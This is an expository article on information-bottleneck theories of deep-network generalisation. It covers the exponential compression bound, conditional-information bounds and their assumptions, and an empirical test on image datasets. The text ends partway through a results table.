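# Bounding a deep network's generalisation error by the information its layers keep about the input

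## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A deep neural network turns an input into a prediction through a sequence of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Training adjusts the layers' weights until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples. A network generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on those. Learning theorists study generalisation by proving bounds, which are inequalities that limit how much worse a network can do on new data, given the number of training examples and some measure of the network's complexity. The usual measures work badly for deep networks. If complexity is measured by the number of weights, for instance, a network with more weights than examples should memorise its training set and fail on new data, yet many such networks generalise well.

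The claim is that a deep network generalises well when its layers discard the information about the input that is not needed to predict the label. A photograph of a dog, for example, contains information about the colour of the lawn and the angle of the light, as well as pixel noise, and none of this is needed to label it "dog". Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began this line of work, which measures complexity by how much information the layers keep about the input.

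### Three forms of the claim

X is the input, Y is its label, S is the training set and n is the number of examples in S. The encoder φ_l is the part of the network from the input up to layer l, and T_l = φ_l(X) is the representation at that layer. I(X;T_l) is the number of bits that T_l carries about the input, and I(X;T_l|Y) is the number it carries about the input once the label is known. The "gap" is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training set. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of S.

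Tishby and his collaborators put forward the exponential compression bound between 2017 and 2019:

gap ≤ √( (2^I(X;T_l) + log(2/δ)) / 2n )

Under this formula, removing one bit of information from a layer tightens the bound about as much as doubling the training set. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Tishby wrote it out in a 2019 paper, which is reprinted in Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Their version bounds the squared gap under three conditions. The input must have very many dimensions, each depending directly on only a few others. The bound covers only typical inputs, which are roughly equally probable and together carry almost all the probability. No pairing of an input with a label may have probability zero or one.

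The exponential bound does not hold in general for a network trained in the ordinary way. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) showed in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* that no such guarantee holds when the network learns its encoder from the same data. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) add that the original proof is incomplete and call the bound a conjecture. They also prove a stronger result for encoders that do not depend on S.

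Their main theorem, the minimum-over-layers bound, covers learned encoders:

gap ≲ min over l of √( (I(X;T_l|Y) + I(φ_l;S) + 1) / n )

The sign ≲ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The new term I(φ_l;S), the encoder-data information, measures how much information the learned encoder contains about the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved the bound assuming a bounded loss, independent training examples, and finite sets of possible inputs and encoders. Any digital computer meets the two finiteness conditions.

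The sum-over-layers bound comes from Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IBNorm*, a paper on how to rescale activations inside a network:

gap ≤ Σ_l √( (I(X;T_l|Y) + C_S + log(2/δ)) / n )

Here C_S grows with the logarithm of the number of functions that a layer can compute. Zou and colleagues present the inequality as a corollary, but they derive it from an extension of an appendix by Kawaguchi and colleagues and do not write out that extension. The inequality is therefore less firmly established than the 2023 theorem.

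### The gap, entropy and mutual information

For a network f and a loss ℓ that scores each prediction against the true label, the generalisation gap is

gap = E[ℓ(f(X),Y)] − (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i),y_i)

The expectation runs over new examples and the sum over the n training examples. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does, the gap cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. A network can have a small gap and still have a large error. For example, a network that ignores its input and always answers "dog" has almost the same error rate on training photographs as on new ones, so its gap is close to zero.

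The entropy of a discrete variable is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), the average number of bits needed to record its value. A fair coin has one bit of entropy. The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the average number of bits still needed by someone who already has T. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

The mutual information between X and T is symmetric in the two variables. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that it is zero exactly when X and T are independent, and that it does not change under any one-to-one relabelling of either. A layer that only rearranges its input reversibly therefore loses no information by this measure, however different the activations look.

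Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;T) also equals H(T) − H(T|X). *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) uses this to derive the upper bound I(X;T) ≤ H(T) ≤ log₂ k for a representation T with k distinct values. When the encoder adds no noise, X determines T, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals the layer's entropy, H(T).

Conditional mutual information applies the same definition within each class of inputs and averages over the classes:

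I(X;T|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|T,Y)

For a noiseless encoder this equals H(T|Y), which measures how much the layer's output varies among inputs with the same label. Kawaguchi and colleagues call it superfluous information.

### Splitting a layer's information in two

The weights of a trained network depend on S, but they are fixed after training, and a new example is independent of them. For that example, T_l depends only on the input X. Once X is known, T_l therefore gives no further information about Y, so I(Y;T_l|X) = 0. This is usually written as the Markov chain Y–X–T_l.

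An identity follows in two lines. The chain rule for mutual information allows two ways of expanding the information that T_l carries about the pair (X,Y):

I(X,Y;T_l) = I(Y;T_l) + I(X;T_l|Y)

I(X,Y;T_l) = I(X;T_l) + I(Y;T_l|X)

The last term is zero, and equating the two lines gives

I(X;T_l) = I(X;T_l|Y) + I(Y;T_l)

The information a layer carries about the input, I(X;T_l), is the sum of its superfluous information, I(X;T_l|Y), and its information about the label, I(Y;T_l). Only the superfluous part can fall to zero without harming prediction. For example, a layer that supports perfect prediction of a balanced two-way label has I(Y;T_l) = 1 bit, so I(X;T_l) cannot fall below one bit, but I(X;T_l|Y) reaches zero when the layer takes a single value for each class. This is why Kawaguchi and colleagues regard replacing I(X;T_l) with I(X;T_l|Y) as a qualitative improvement and not just a tighter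 bound.

Expanding I(Y;X,T_l) in both orders gives, by the same reasoning, I(X;Y) = I(Y;T_l) + I(X;Y|T_l). The last term is never negative, so I(Y;T_l) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the data-processing inequality. Processing the input cannot add information about the label. Each layer works only on the output of the one before, so the inequality applies at every layer, and I(Y;T_l), I(X;T_l) and I(X;T_l|Y) can only fall or stay level with depth. Later layers therefore cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer has lost, as Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) pointed out in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, so a network has to be selective about what it discards.

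### The information bottleneck

The formal version of that selectiveness is older than its use in deep learning. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of the relevant part of a signal. Their example was speech: a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps all the words. They proposed to choose a representation T of X, possibly a random one, that minimises

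I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The number β sets how heavily losing information about Y is penalised. At β = 0, the best representation maps every input to one point. As β grows, the representation can become arbitrarily detailed. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy give the equivalent constrained problem of minimising I(X;T) while keeping I(Y;T) above a chosen threshold.

Substituting the identity turns the objective into I(X;T|Y) − (β − 1) I(T;Y). At β = 1 this reduces to the superfluous information, I(X;T|Y), and Zou and colleagues use this equality to restate their bound in bottleneck terms. But a constant representation also minimises the objective at β = 1, giving a value of zero, even though it carries no information about the label. The objective favours representations that predict the label only when β exceeds 1.

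In 1999, Tishby and colleagues assumed that the joint distribution of X and Y was known and did not address learning from samples, so they made no claim that their objective would improve generalisation. Tishby and Zaslavsky added a claim about generalisation in 2015, writing that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". Kawaguchi and colleagues make the weaker claim that controlling the information in the layers is one way to control the generalisation gap, but not a necessary one.

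The 1999 paper supplies the count that the exponential bound relies on. There are about 2^H(X) typical inputs, and about 2^H(X|T) of them share a given value of T. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2^I(X;T) groups of inputs that the representation keeps apart.

### Why the number of hypotheses matters

An elementary theorem about finite sets of hypotheses connects the number of groups to the generalisation gap. A hypothesis h is one complete rule for predicting labels. Let H (distinct from the entropy H(X)) be a finite set of |H| such rules, chosen before anyone sees the data, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1.

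Take a single rule h first. Its training loss is an average of n independent numbers, each with mean equal to the expected loss of h. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses in this way, limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

P(gap of h > t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

That is not yet enough for learning, because a training algorithm picks its rule after looking at S and may pick the very one whose training loss is low by luck. The remedy is to control all the rules at once. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

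P(some h in H has gap > t) ≤ |H| e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H, including the one that training selects, satisfies

gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This form appears in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). A two-sided version, which also limits how far the training loss can exceed the expected loss, replaces |H| with 2|H|. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the logarithm of |H| as the penalty for searching over the class. The logarithm keeps this penalty mild for small classes, but a network's class is very large. A million 32-bit weights allow 2^32,000,000 settings, whose natural logarithm is about 22 million, so the bound stays vacuous until n passes roughly 11 million examples.

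Every later argument about compression replaces |H| with a smaller count. If a layer has k distinct values, the layers above it can compute at most 2^k different two-way labellings, however many weights they have, and ln|H| drops to k ln 2. Replacing k with 2^I(X;T_l) gives roughly the exponential form. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) handles infinite classes by covering the set of networks with finitely many small balls, which can be counted. In all these cases, H must still be fixed before the data are seen. A trained layer does not meet this condition because it depends on the data, and this causes most of the later problems.

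### Eight inputs and three layers

Let X take the values 1 to 8 with equal probability, so H(X) = 3 bits. The label Y is 0 for inputs 1 to 4 and 1 for inputs 5 to 8. Layer 1 keeps all eight values distinct. Layer 2 merges neighbours into the pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8}. Layer 3 merges these pairs into the two halves {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}. No layer merges inputs with different labels, so each keeps the full bit of information about Y.

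| Layer | Distinct values | I(X;T_l) | I(Y;T_l) | Superfluous information | Two-way labellings of the values | Finite-class bound at n = 100, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 256 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 16 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 4 | 0.15 |

The superfluous column follows from the identity by subtraction, and it can be checked directly using the four inputs with label 0. Among these, layer 1 takes four equally likely values (2 bits), layer 2 takes two (1 bit) and layer 3 takes one (0 bits). In every row, 2^I(X;T_l) equals the number of distinct values because they are equally likely. The example does not meet the conditions of the exponential bound, since it has only eight inputs and half of the input-label pairs have probability zero. The finite-class bound requires neither condition and applies to each row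 if the grouping is fixed in advance.

If layer 3 instead records only whether the input is odd or even, it still has two values and one bit of I(X;T_l), and the finite-class bound is still 0.15. But odd and even inputs are spread equally over both labels, so I(Y;T_l) is zero and the whole bit is superfluous. Any classifier built on this layer is wrong half the time on new data. I(X;T_l) alone cannot distinguish this layer from the ideal one, but the superfluous information can, because it is 1 bit for this layer and 0 bits for the ideal one.

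Finally, suppose that training chooses the two groups of layer 3 freely after seeing the data. I(X;T_3) is still at most one bit for each choice of groups. But by choosing the groups and their labels, training can produce any of the 256 two-way labellings of the eight inputs, so the finite-class bound goes back up from 0.15 to 0.21. Compression no longer lowers the bound because training now also searches over encoders. The term I(φ_l;S) in the minimum-over-layers bound accounts for that search. If layer 1 copies the input, its encoder holds no information about the training set S, and only its 2 superfluous bits add to its bound. Layer 3 has no superfluous bits, but its bound increases with the information its encoder holds about S.

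## The first sample bounds, 2008 to 2018

The 1999 bottleneck method assumes that the joint distribution of inputs and labels is known. In practice, its users did not know this distribution, so they used the frequency of each input-label pair in their sample instead. *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, 2010), which began as a 2008 conference paper, gave the first guarantees for this practice.

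Their theorems bound the error in estimating information, |I(Y;T) − Î(Y;T)|, where the hat marks a value computed from the sample. This error is different from the generalisation gap. Suppose a layer takes one value for every dog and another for every cat. The layer carries one bit about the label, and the estimate from a balanced sample is also one bit. But mutual information does not depend on how a classifier uses the layer, so a classifier that swaps the two values can get every photograph wrong even though the estimate is exact.

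### A representation fixed in advance

Let |T| be the number of values that T can take, and |X| and |Y| the numbers of possible inputs and labels. If T does not depend on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|I(Y;T) − Î(Y;T)| ≤ (3|T| + 2) ln n · √( ln(4/δ) / 2n ) + ((|Y| + 1)(|T| + 1) − 4) / n

The proof starts from Î(Y;T) = Ĥ(Y) + Ĥ(T) − Ĥ(Y,T) and bounds how much this estimate can change when one training example changes. Each affected frequency changes by at most 1/n, which changes its term in the entropy by at most ln n / n. At most two terms change in Ĥ(Y), |T| in Ĥ(T) and 2|T| in Ĥ(Y,T), so the whole estimate changes by at most (3|T| + 2) ln n / n. The first term of the bound then follows from McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function that no single example can change by much.

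The second term covers bias, since an entropy computed from sample frequencies differs from the true entropy even on average. For a variable with k values, the bias is at most (k − 1)/n, and adding these bounds for T, Y and the pair (Y,T) gives the second term.

The bound depends on |T|, the number of values the layer can take, but not on the number of possible inputs, which could even be infinite. The guarantee is still weak at ordinary sample sizes. For a two-valued layer, a two-way label and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below one bit, the most that I(Y;T) can be, only after about 31,000 examples. At a million examples it is still 0.24 bits.

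### A representation chosen from the sample

A trained layer meets that theorem's condition only if its information is estimated on examples not used to train it. Shamir and colleagues proved a different bound for a T chosen using the same sample as the estimate. That bound holds for every possible T at once.

The sample misjudges the frequency of a value t by Σ_x p(t|x)(p(x) − p̂(x)), where p̂(x) is the share of training examples equal to x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the distance between p and p̂ multiplied by √V_t, where

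V_t = Σ_x ( p(t|x) − average of p(t|x) over all inputs )²

The distance between p and p̂ shrinks like 1/√n and does not depend on T, so the proof does not require counting encoders. Only V_t depends on T. It measures how much the probability of the value t varies across inputs. It is zero when T is independent of the input and reaches its maximum, |X|/4, when a noiseless layer maps exactly half of the inputs to t.

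This is bad news for ordinary networks, whose layers add no noise. Shamir and colleagues' worst case is a noiseless map that splits the inputs into equal groups, and there the error bound becomes

|I(Y;T) − Î(Y;T)| ≲ √( |T||X| / n )

The number of possible inputs is back, and it came back as soon as T was allowed to depend on the sample.

A further theorem puts I(X;T) into the bound. Bayes' rule rewrites p(t|x) as p(t)p(x|t)/p(x), and the smallest possible denominator is p(x_min), the probability of the rarest input. What is left is the distance between p(x|t) and p(x). Pinsker's inequality limits that distance by the square root of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the average of this divergence over t is exactly I(X;T). The leading term is then

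|I(Y;T) − Î(Y;T)| ≲ (1/p(x_min)) · √( |T| I(X;T) / n )

Shamir and colleagues took this as a reason to penalise I(X;T) during learning. They also noted that nobody can compute the bound from data alone, since it contains the true I(X;T). The information form is usually looser than the worst-case bound. When inputs are equally likely, 1/p(x_min) equals |X|, so the information form is tighter only when I(X;T) is below about 1/|X|, ignoring constants.

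They did link I(Y;T) to classification error for documents, where the classifier sees many words drawn from the same class. If the classes are equally far apart, the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of words times I(Y;T)/(|Y| − 1). They presented this only as a first step. The result does not carry over to a network that labels one image at a time, because the network does not have many draws from the same class to average over.

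### From the number of values to 2^I(X;T_l)

Tishby and Zaslavsky brought these results to deep networks in 2015. They treated each layer as a representation T_l with K possible values and restated the bounds as

I(Y;T_l) ≤ Î(Y;T_l) + O( K|Y| / √n )

I(X;T_l) ≤ Î(X;T_l) + O( K / √n )

They then argued that the number of values overstates a layer's complexity and that its effective description length is a better measure, which gives K ≈ 2^I(X;T_l). Each extra bit doubles the error term, and it takes four times as many examples to offset this. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*, also concludes that more complex representations need exponentially more data for an accurate estimate.

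The raw input has more information about the label than any hidden layer, but it also has by far the largest K, so the bound guarantees nothing for it. As a representation gets simpler, both the information it captures and the error term fall. The worst-case guarantee is best at some intermediate point, and Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that hidden layers must compress the input to get near it. They saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach that point, though they expected training to move layers towards it.

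The argument has three weak steps. First, an upper bound cannot show that compression is necessary, because the error can be small even when the bound is large.

The restated bounds also omit |X|, as does the theorem for a representation fixed in advance. But training fits hidden layers to the sample, and the theorems that cover representations learned from the sample depend on |X| or on p(x_min).

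Finally, 2^I(X;T_l) can be much smaller than K when some values are more likely than others. For example, a noiseless layer might have 1,024 values, one with probability 0.9 and the rest equally likely. Its entropy is about 1.47 bits, so 2^I(X;T_l) is about 2.8. The theorem gives a bound for K = 1,024. Replacing K with 2.8 gives a far smaller number, which nobody had proved to be a valid bound.

### A bound on the loss itself

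Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega (2018), in *The Role of Information Complexity and Randomization in Representation Learning*, moved from the error in estimating information to the generalisation gap. Their loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over any noise in the encoder. The link to classification is direct here, since an expected loss of L limits the error rate to 1 − e^(−L). With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap satisfies

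gap ≤ A √Î(X;T) · ln n / √n + (BΛ + C) / √n + O( ln n / n )

Î(X;T) is estimated from the training inputs, so it is computable in principle, unlike the true I(X;T) in the earlier bound. The inequality holds for all encoders in the class at once, including the trained one.

The term Λ concerns the decoder, the part of the classifier that turns T into a prediction. For each value t, the reference decoder predicts each label with a probability equal to its frequency among the training examples sent to t. For this decoder Λ is zero, so the bound depends only on the encoder. Kawaguchi and colleagues distinguish the result from deep learning because the reference decoder has no weights to learn, whereas the upper layers of a network do.

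Vera and colleagues allow other decoders, provided that these give every label at least some minimum probability, but this can add a large term, Λ, to the bound. Rearranging their definition gives Λ = σ√(2|X||Y|), where σ is the standard deviation, over all input-label pairs, of the difference between the loss under the chosen decoder and the loss under the counting decoder. Unless the trained upper layers come very close to the counting decoder, this term alone grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

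The bound suggests minimising the training loss plus λ√Î(X;T) for some multiplier λ. *The Role of the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2018), a shorter conference paper by the same three researchers, describes this as equivalent to optimising the bottleneck objective on the training data. The longer paper notes that the two differ by the square root. It also notes that limiting the information in T lowers the bound on the gap but raises the lowest error rate that any decoder can reach.

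In experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they compared their measure of information with the gap. The two changed in similar ways as the noise in the representation varied. The measure also grew with the number of hidden units, and it detected training sets whose true labels they had replaced with random or shifted ones. These results support Î(X;T) as an indicator of overfitting in these networks, but they do not test the inequality, because its right-hand side is far too large to compare with any measured gap.

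### Constants as large as the input space

The size of the right-hand side comes mostly from A, which exceeds 1/p(x_min). This was Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues' main objection to the information bounds of Shamir and Vera. Both bounds require finite sets of inputs and labels, and every input must have a probability above zero. Since the probabilities of |X| inputs add up to one, the smallest, p(x_min), is at most 1/|X|. A is therefore at least the number of possible inputs, and more if some inputs are rarer than others.

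Leaving out logarithmic factors in n, which only makes the requirement milder, they found that a guaranteed error of at most ε takes

n > C² ln(1/δ) Î(X;T) / ε², with C > 1/p(x_min) ≥ |X|

Here C is the large constant, which corresponds to A in Vera's bound. The formula is easy to evaluate for black-and-white images with one bit per pixel. The table assumes that all images are equally likely, which is the most favourable case, and that the layer keeps a single bit, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

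| Image size in pixels | Possible images | Training examples required, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 5 × 10^7 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^17 |
| 10 × 10 | 10^30 | 3 × 10^62 |
| 28 × 28 | 10^236 | 2 × 10^474 |

The last row is for images the size of an MNIST digit, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. Most arrangements of pixels never occur as digits, so the true |X| is much smaller, but this does not lower the requirement enough. If only 2^100 of the 28 × 28 images could occur, the bound would still require as many samples as in the 10 × 10 row.

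The top row is more damaging because it can be compared with the case of no compression. There are 2^512 ways to label 512 images with two labels, and the finite-class bound for the error rate covers all of them with about 18,000 examples. The compression bound requires 54 million, though it concerns a different loss.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues explain that with so many examples, a learner could look up the answer for every input and would have no need to generalise. On average, it takes 1/p(x_min) draws to see the rarest input once, and C² draws are enough to see every input. The remaining factor, ln(1/δ) Î(X;T)/ε², means that each input would be seen many times.

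Vera and colleagues meant their inequality to show which quantities matter and how they trade off, not to be tight. In their training rule, the free multiplier λ replaces the constant. This is a fair defence of the rule as a heuristic, but once λ is free, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the size of the gap, so it cannot explain why a particular network generalises.

In a 2019 study of both sets of results that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues discuss, Borja Rodríguez Gálvez pointed out that the bounds also grow with the number of values the representation can take. In practice, that number is usually too large for the bounds to be useful. In Vera's bound, the constant C includes the term 2|T|/e. A layer of ten on/off units has 1,024 possible values, and this term alone, divided by √n, stays above 1 until n passes about 570,000. For a hundred such units, n would have to pass about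 10^60.

A smaller layer would solve that problem but not the one with p(x_min). Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that an encoder with only two values can still memorise the training labels, and that any bound covering every possible encoder has to allow for this. They argue that better proofs might reduce the constants, but that without some restriction on the encoder or the data, a guarantee will still require a sample containing almost every possible input.

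## The exponential compression bound, 2017 to 2022

The bounds of Shamir and Vera cover every input, however rare, so they contain constants at least as large as the number of possible inputs. Naftali Tishby's next proposal covers only typical inputs, which removes those constants. The one-bit layer that needed at least 2 × 10^474 training examples on MNIST-sized images needs 285 under the new formula, whatever the image size. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues thought an exponential saving like this could make Tishby's the first information-bottleneck theory usable in practice.

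### From lectures to a written proof

Tishby lectured on the bound before a written proof appeared. In August 2017, AI researchers were widely sharing a video of a talk he had given in Berlin, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017). Weng (2017) wrote up one of his talks the following month and gave the bound as

gap² < ( 2^I(X;T_l) + log(1/δ) ) / 2n

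Tishby (2017), in *Information Theory of Deep Learning*, the abstract of a lecture at the Technion that November, promised a proof of this "input-compression bound". He also promised to prove a much stronger claim, that in a large network the last hidden layer's I(X;T_l) and I(T_l;Y) together determine how many examples the network needs and how accurate it can be. Tishby (2018), in an abstract with the same title for a school on information theory, repeated both promises. Proving the stronger claim would require a matching lower bound, but the proof that followed contains only an upper bound.

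In their lecture slides *The Information Theory of Deep Learning*, Tishby, Zaslavsky and Schwartz-Ziv (2018) present the bound as a replacement for older bounds that get worse as a network grows.

Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby gave the proof in an appendix to their 2019 paper, which Shwartz-Ziv's thesis still lists as unpublished. The written version has log(2/δ) instead of log(1/δ), a negligible difference, because it bounds the generalisation gap in both directions.

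### Counting cells

The proof starts from the finite-class bound. If the labels are binary and the rules are unrestricted, there are 2^|X| possible rules. The proof aims to replace |X| with something far smaller in three steps.

The first step counts the inputs that matter. Suppose that an input has d parts, such as pixels, and that each part depends directly on only a few others. The probability of a whole input is then roughly a product of d local factors:

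p(x) ≈ Π_i p(x_i | neighbours of x_i)

The quantity −log₂ p(x) is a sum of d terms. When d is large, this sum usually differs from its mean, the entropy H(X), by only a small fraction of its size. Nearly every input that occurs therefore has a probability of roughly 2^(−H(X)). These probabilities add up to almost one, so there are about 2^H(X) such inputs, which form the typical set. For example, if black-and-white images have 1,000 independent pixels, each black with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.469 bits per pixel, so about 2^469 of the 2^1000 possible images account for almost all the probability.

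Inputs that the layer T_l maps to the same value form a cell. By the same reasoning, each cell contains about 2^H(X|T_l) typical inputs, so there are about 2^I(X;T_l) cells, as in the 1999 count.

Finally, the layers above T_l must give every input in a cell the same label. With two labels, they can therefore compute at most 2^(2^I(X;T_l)) different rules. The natural logarithm of that number is 2^I(X;T_l) · ln 2, and the finite-class bound becomes

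gap ≤ √( (2^I(X;T_l) · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The published form omits a factor of ln 2, about 0.69. With two labels this is harmless, because it only makes the bound larger. With k labels there are k^(2^I(X;T_l)) rules and the omitted factor is ln k, which exceeds 1 for three or more labels. For a ten-label problem such as MNIST, the published formula therefore gives a smaller bound than the proof supports.

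The steps are exact in simple cases. Suppose the input is 100 independent fair coin flips and the layer copies the first ten. The 2^100 equally likely inputs fall into 2^10 = 1,024 cells, with 2^90 inputs in each. The classifier can label these cells in 2^1024 ways, and the finite-class bound applies without approximation. The bound would be the same if the input had a million flips, or if the layers above had a billion weights.

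### What one bit is worth

Tishby and colleagues state in their slides that K bits of compression are like a factor of 2^K in training examples. This is because the leading term of the bound is the number of cells divided by 2n. Removing one bit halves the number of cells, and doubling the training set doubles n, so either change doubles the number of examples per cell. The table shows this ratio for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01.

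| I(X;T_l) | Cells | Examples per cell | Published bound | With ln 2 (two labels) | With ln 10 (ten labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | 1,563 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 49 | 0.101 | 0.085 | 0.154 |
| 14 bits | 16,384 | 3.1 | 0.405 | 0.337 | 0.614 |
| 17 bits | 131,072 | 0.4 | 1.145 | 0.953 | 1.737 |

At 14 bits, dropping one bit lowers the published bound from 0.405 to 0.286, and so does raising n to 100,000. Because of the square root, each bit dropped cuts the bound by about 29 per cent. The published bound reaches 1 when the number of cells is about 2n, here at 16.6 bits. This is why Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues state that the benefit begins once I(X;T_l) falls below log 2n. They expected the last hidden layers to compress to a few bits, well inside the useful range. A layer that kept only the label of a balanced ten-way problem would have 3.3 bits and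 a published bound of 0.012.

When a layer keeps only a few bits about the input, removing one bit no longer lowers the bound as much as doubling the data. Going from two bits to one lowers it only from 0.0096 to 0.0085, because the term log(2/δ) makes up most of the bound. Doubling the data instead would lower it to 0.0068.

The 2^M equivalence between compression and training data also applies only to an upper bound, which the true gap need not follow. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, misses this distinction when it describes the equivalence as something that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had demonstrated. More data usually lowers the error itself, whereas removing a bit that the label needs raises the error while improving the bound. According to slides by Tishby and his colleagues, fitting more training data also requires more information in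 the hidden layers, so a rise in I(X;T_l) may partly offset the effect of doubling n.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires the input to follow an ergodic Markov random field, which means that its parts interact locally and that averages over a large input settle near their expected values. The slides list images, speech, text and long molecular sequences as examples. The theorem holds "for large enough d", but it gives no rate or error term, so it guarantees nothing definite about an image with 784 pixels. Even when the inputs are typical, the cells may not be about equally likely, and the count of 2^I(X;T_l) can then be badly wrong.

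A further condition keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1 so that the proof can treat the logarithmic loss as bounded, which Hoeffding's inequality requires. As written, the condition applies to the joint probability p(x,y), but this can't stay above a fixed positive minimum as the input grows, because a total probability of one is divided among more and more inputs. Elsewhere in the paper, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues apply a similar condition to p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input. This version is consistent, and it excludes problems in which the input determines the label with certainty.

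Even then, the logarithmic loss is bounded only if the classifier's predicted probabilities stay above some positive minimum. If that minimum is 0.01, the loss can reach 4.6, and Hoeffding's inequality multiplies the whole bound by about that amount. The published form has no such factor. The error rate doesn't need one because it always lies between 0 and 1.

The last step of the count allows any labelling of the cells. The upper layers may be unable to compute most of these labellings, so including them all can only loosen the bound. But some cells, like those that only separated odd inputs from even ones, have no good labelling. For a good labelling to exist, nearly all the inputs in each cell must share a label, and this has to be established from a finite sample. The slides therefore add a second loss for the error in estimating I(T_l;Y), which also grows with 2^I(X;T_l). Theorem 1 of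 the 2019 paper omits this loss and bounds only the gap.

Most importantly, the cells must be fixed before anyone draws the sample. Training chooses the cells using the sample, which Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues acknowledge "can lead to considerable overfitting". Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. Once the training error levels off, differences between batches dominate the adjustments and the weights begin to move at random. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue in the 2019 paper that this diffusion erases details of the input that do not affect the loss, and that it also prevents the overfitting.

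The erasure argument, if it is right, limits how much information a layer keeps, but not how far the choice of cells depends on the training labels. That dependence defeats the exponential guarantee in the result by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, and the paper gives no bound on the dependence.

The authors also raise a related problem. When I(T_l;Y) is low, the number of encoders with a given I(X;T_l) grows exponentially with d, so the count of rules seems to lack an exponential factor. They reply that training almost never reaches most of these encoders, and that few remain as I(T_l;Y) approaches the best value possible for that amount of compression. This may be true of real training, but the proof does not use it. A finite-class bound must count every rule that training could have selected, unless a further argument shows how unlikely the omitted rules are.

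In their 2019 paper, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied when compression happens during training. They tracked the information in a network with five hidden layers trained on MNIST. For a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they tracked an upper limit on the information, because they could not estimate the information itself at that scale. The paper does not compare the right-hand side of Theorem 1 with a measured generalisation gap.

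### An attempt to falsify the bound

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, and believed they were the first to do so. They needed networks whose mutual information they could determine, so they used infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks. As a network's layers grow wider, the effect of training approaches one given by a formula that a computer can evaluate. The networks in an ensemble differ only in their random starting weights, and for any one input their outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and spread.

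This spread acts as noise in the representation, which here is the final layer's output. Galloway and colleagues could then bound the information from above:

I(X;T) ≤ E[ (1/n) Σ_i log( p(t_i|x_i) / average of p(t_i|x_j) over j ≠ i ) ]

Each term in the upper bound uses the ratio between the probability of an output t_i given the training input x_i that produced it and its average probability given the other training inputs. If different inputs give overlapping outputs, the ratio is near one and the information is low. A similar formula that includes x_i in the average gives a lower bound, but this cannot exceed log n. They therefore discarded every case in which the upper bound exceeded log n.

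The discarded cases would almost certainly have satisfied the bound, so leaving them out does not make the results look better. In these cases the upper bound on the information is more than log n, which makes the bound on the generalisation gap larger than 0.7. A two-way classifier would need a test accuracy below 30 per cent to violate it.

They used five image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT (satellite images). From each they made two-way tasks, such as telling the digits 0 and 1 apart. In the first experiment they trained 900 models per dataset on nine such tasks and checked each model at five points during training. They chose the settings at random, including the number of layers (one to five), the number of training examples (250 to 2,000) and the strength of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every training label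 exactly. The second experiment used all 45 pairs of classes, with 1,000 or 2,000 training examples, and checked the models only at the end of training. With δ = 0.05, the bound should hold in at least 95 per cent of cases.

| Dataset | Bound held during training | Bound held at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | 100% | 100% |
| EuroSAT | 93.6% | 95.0% |
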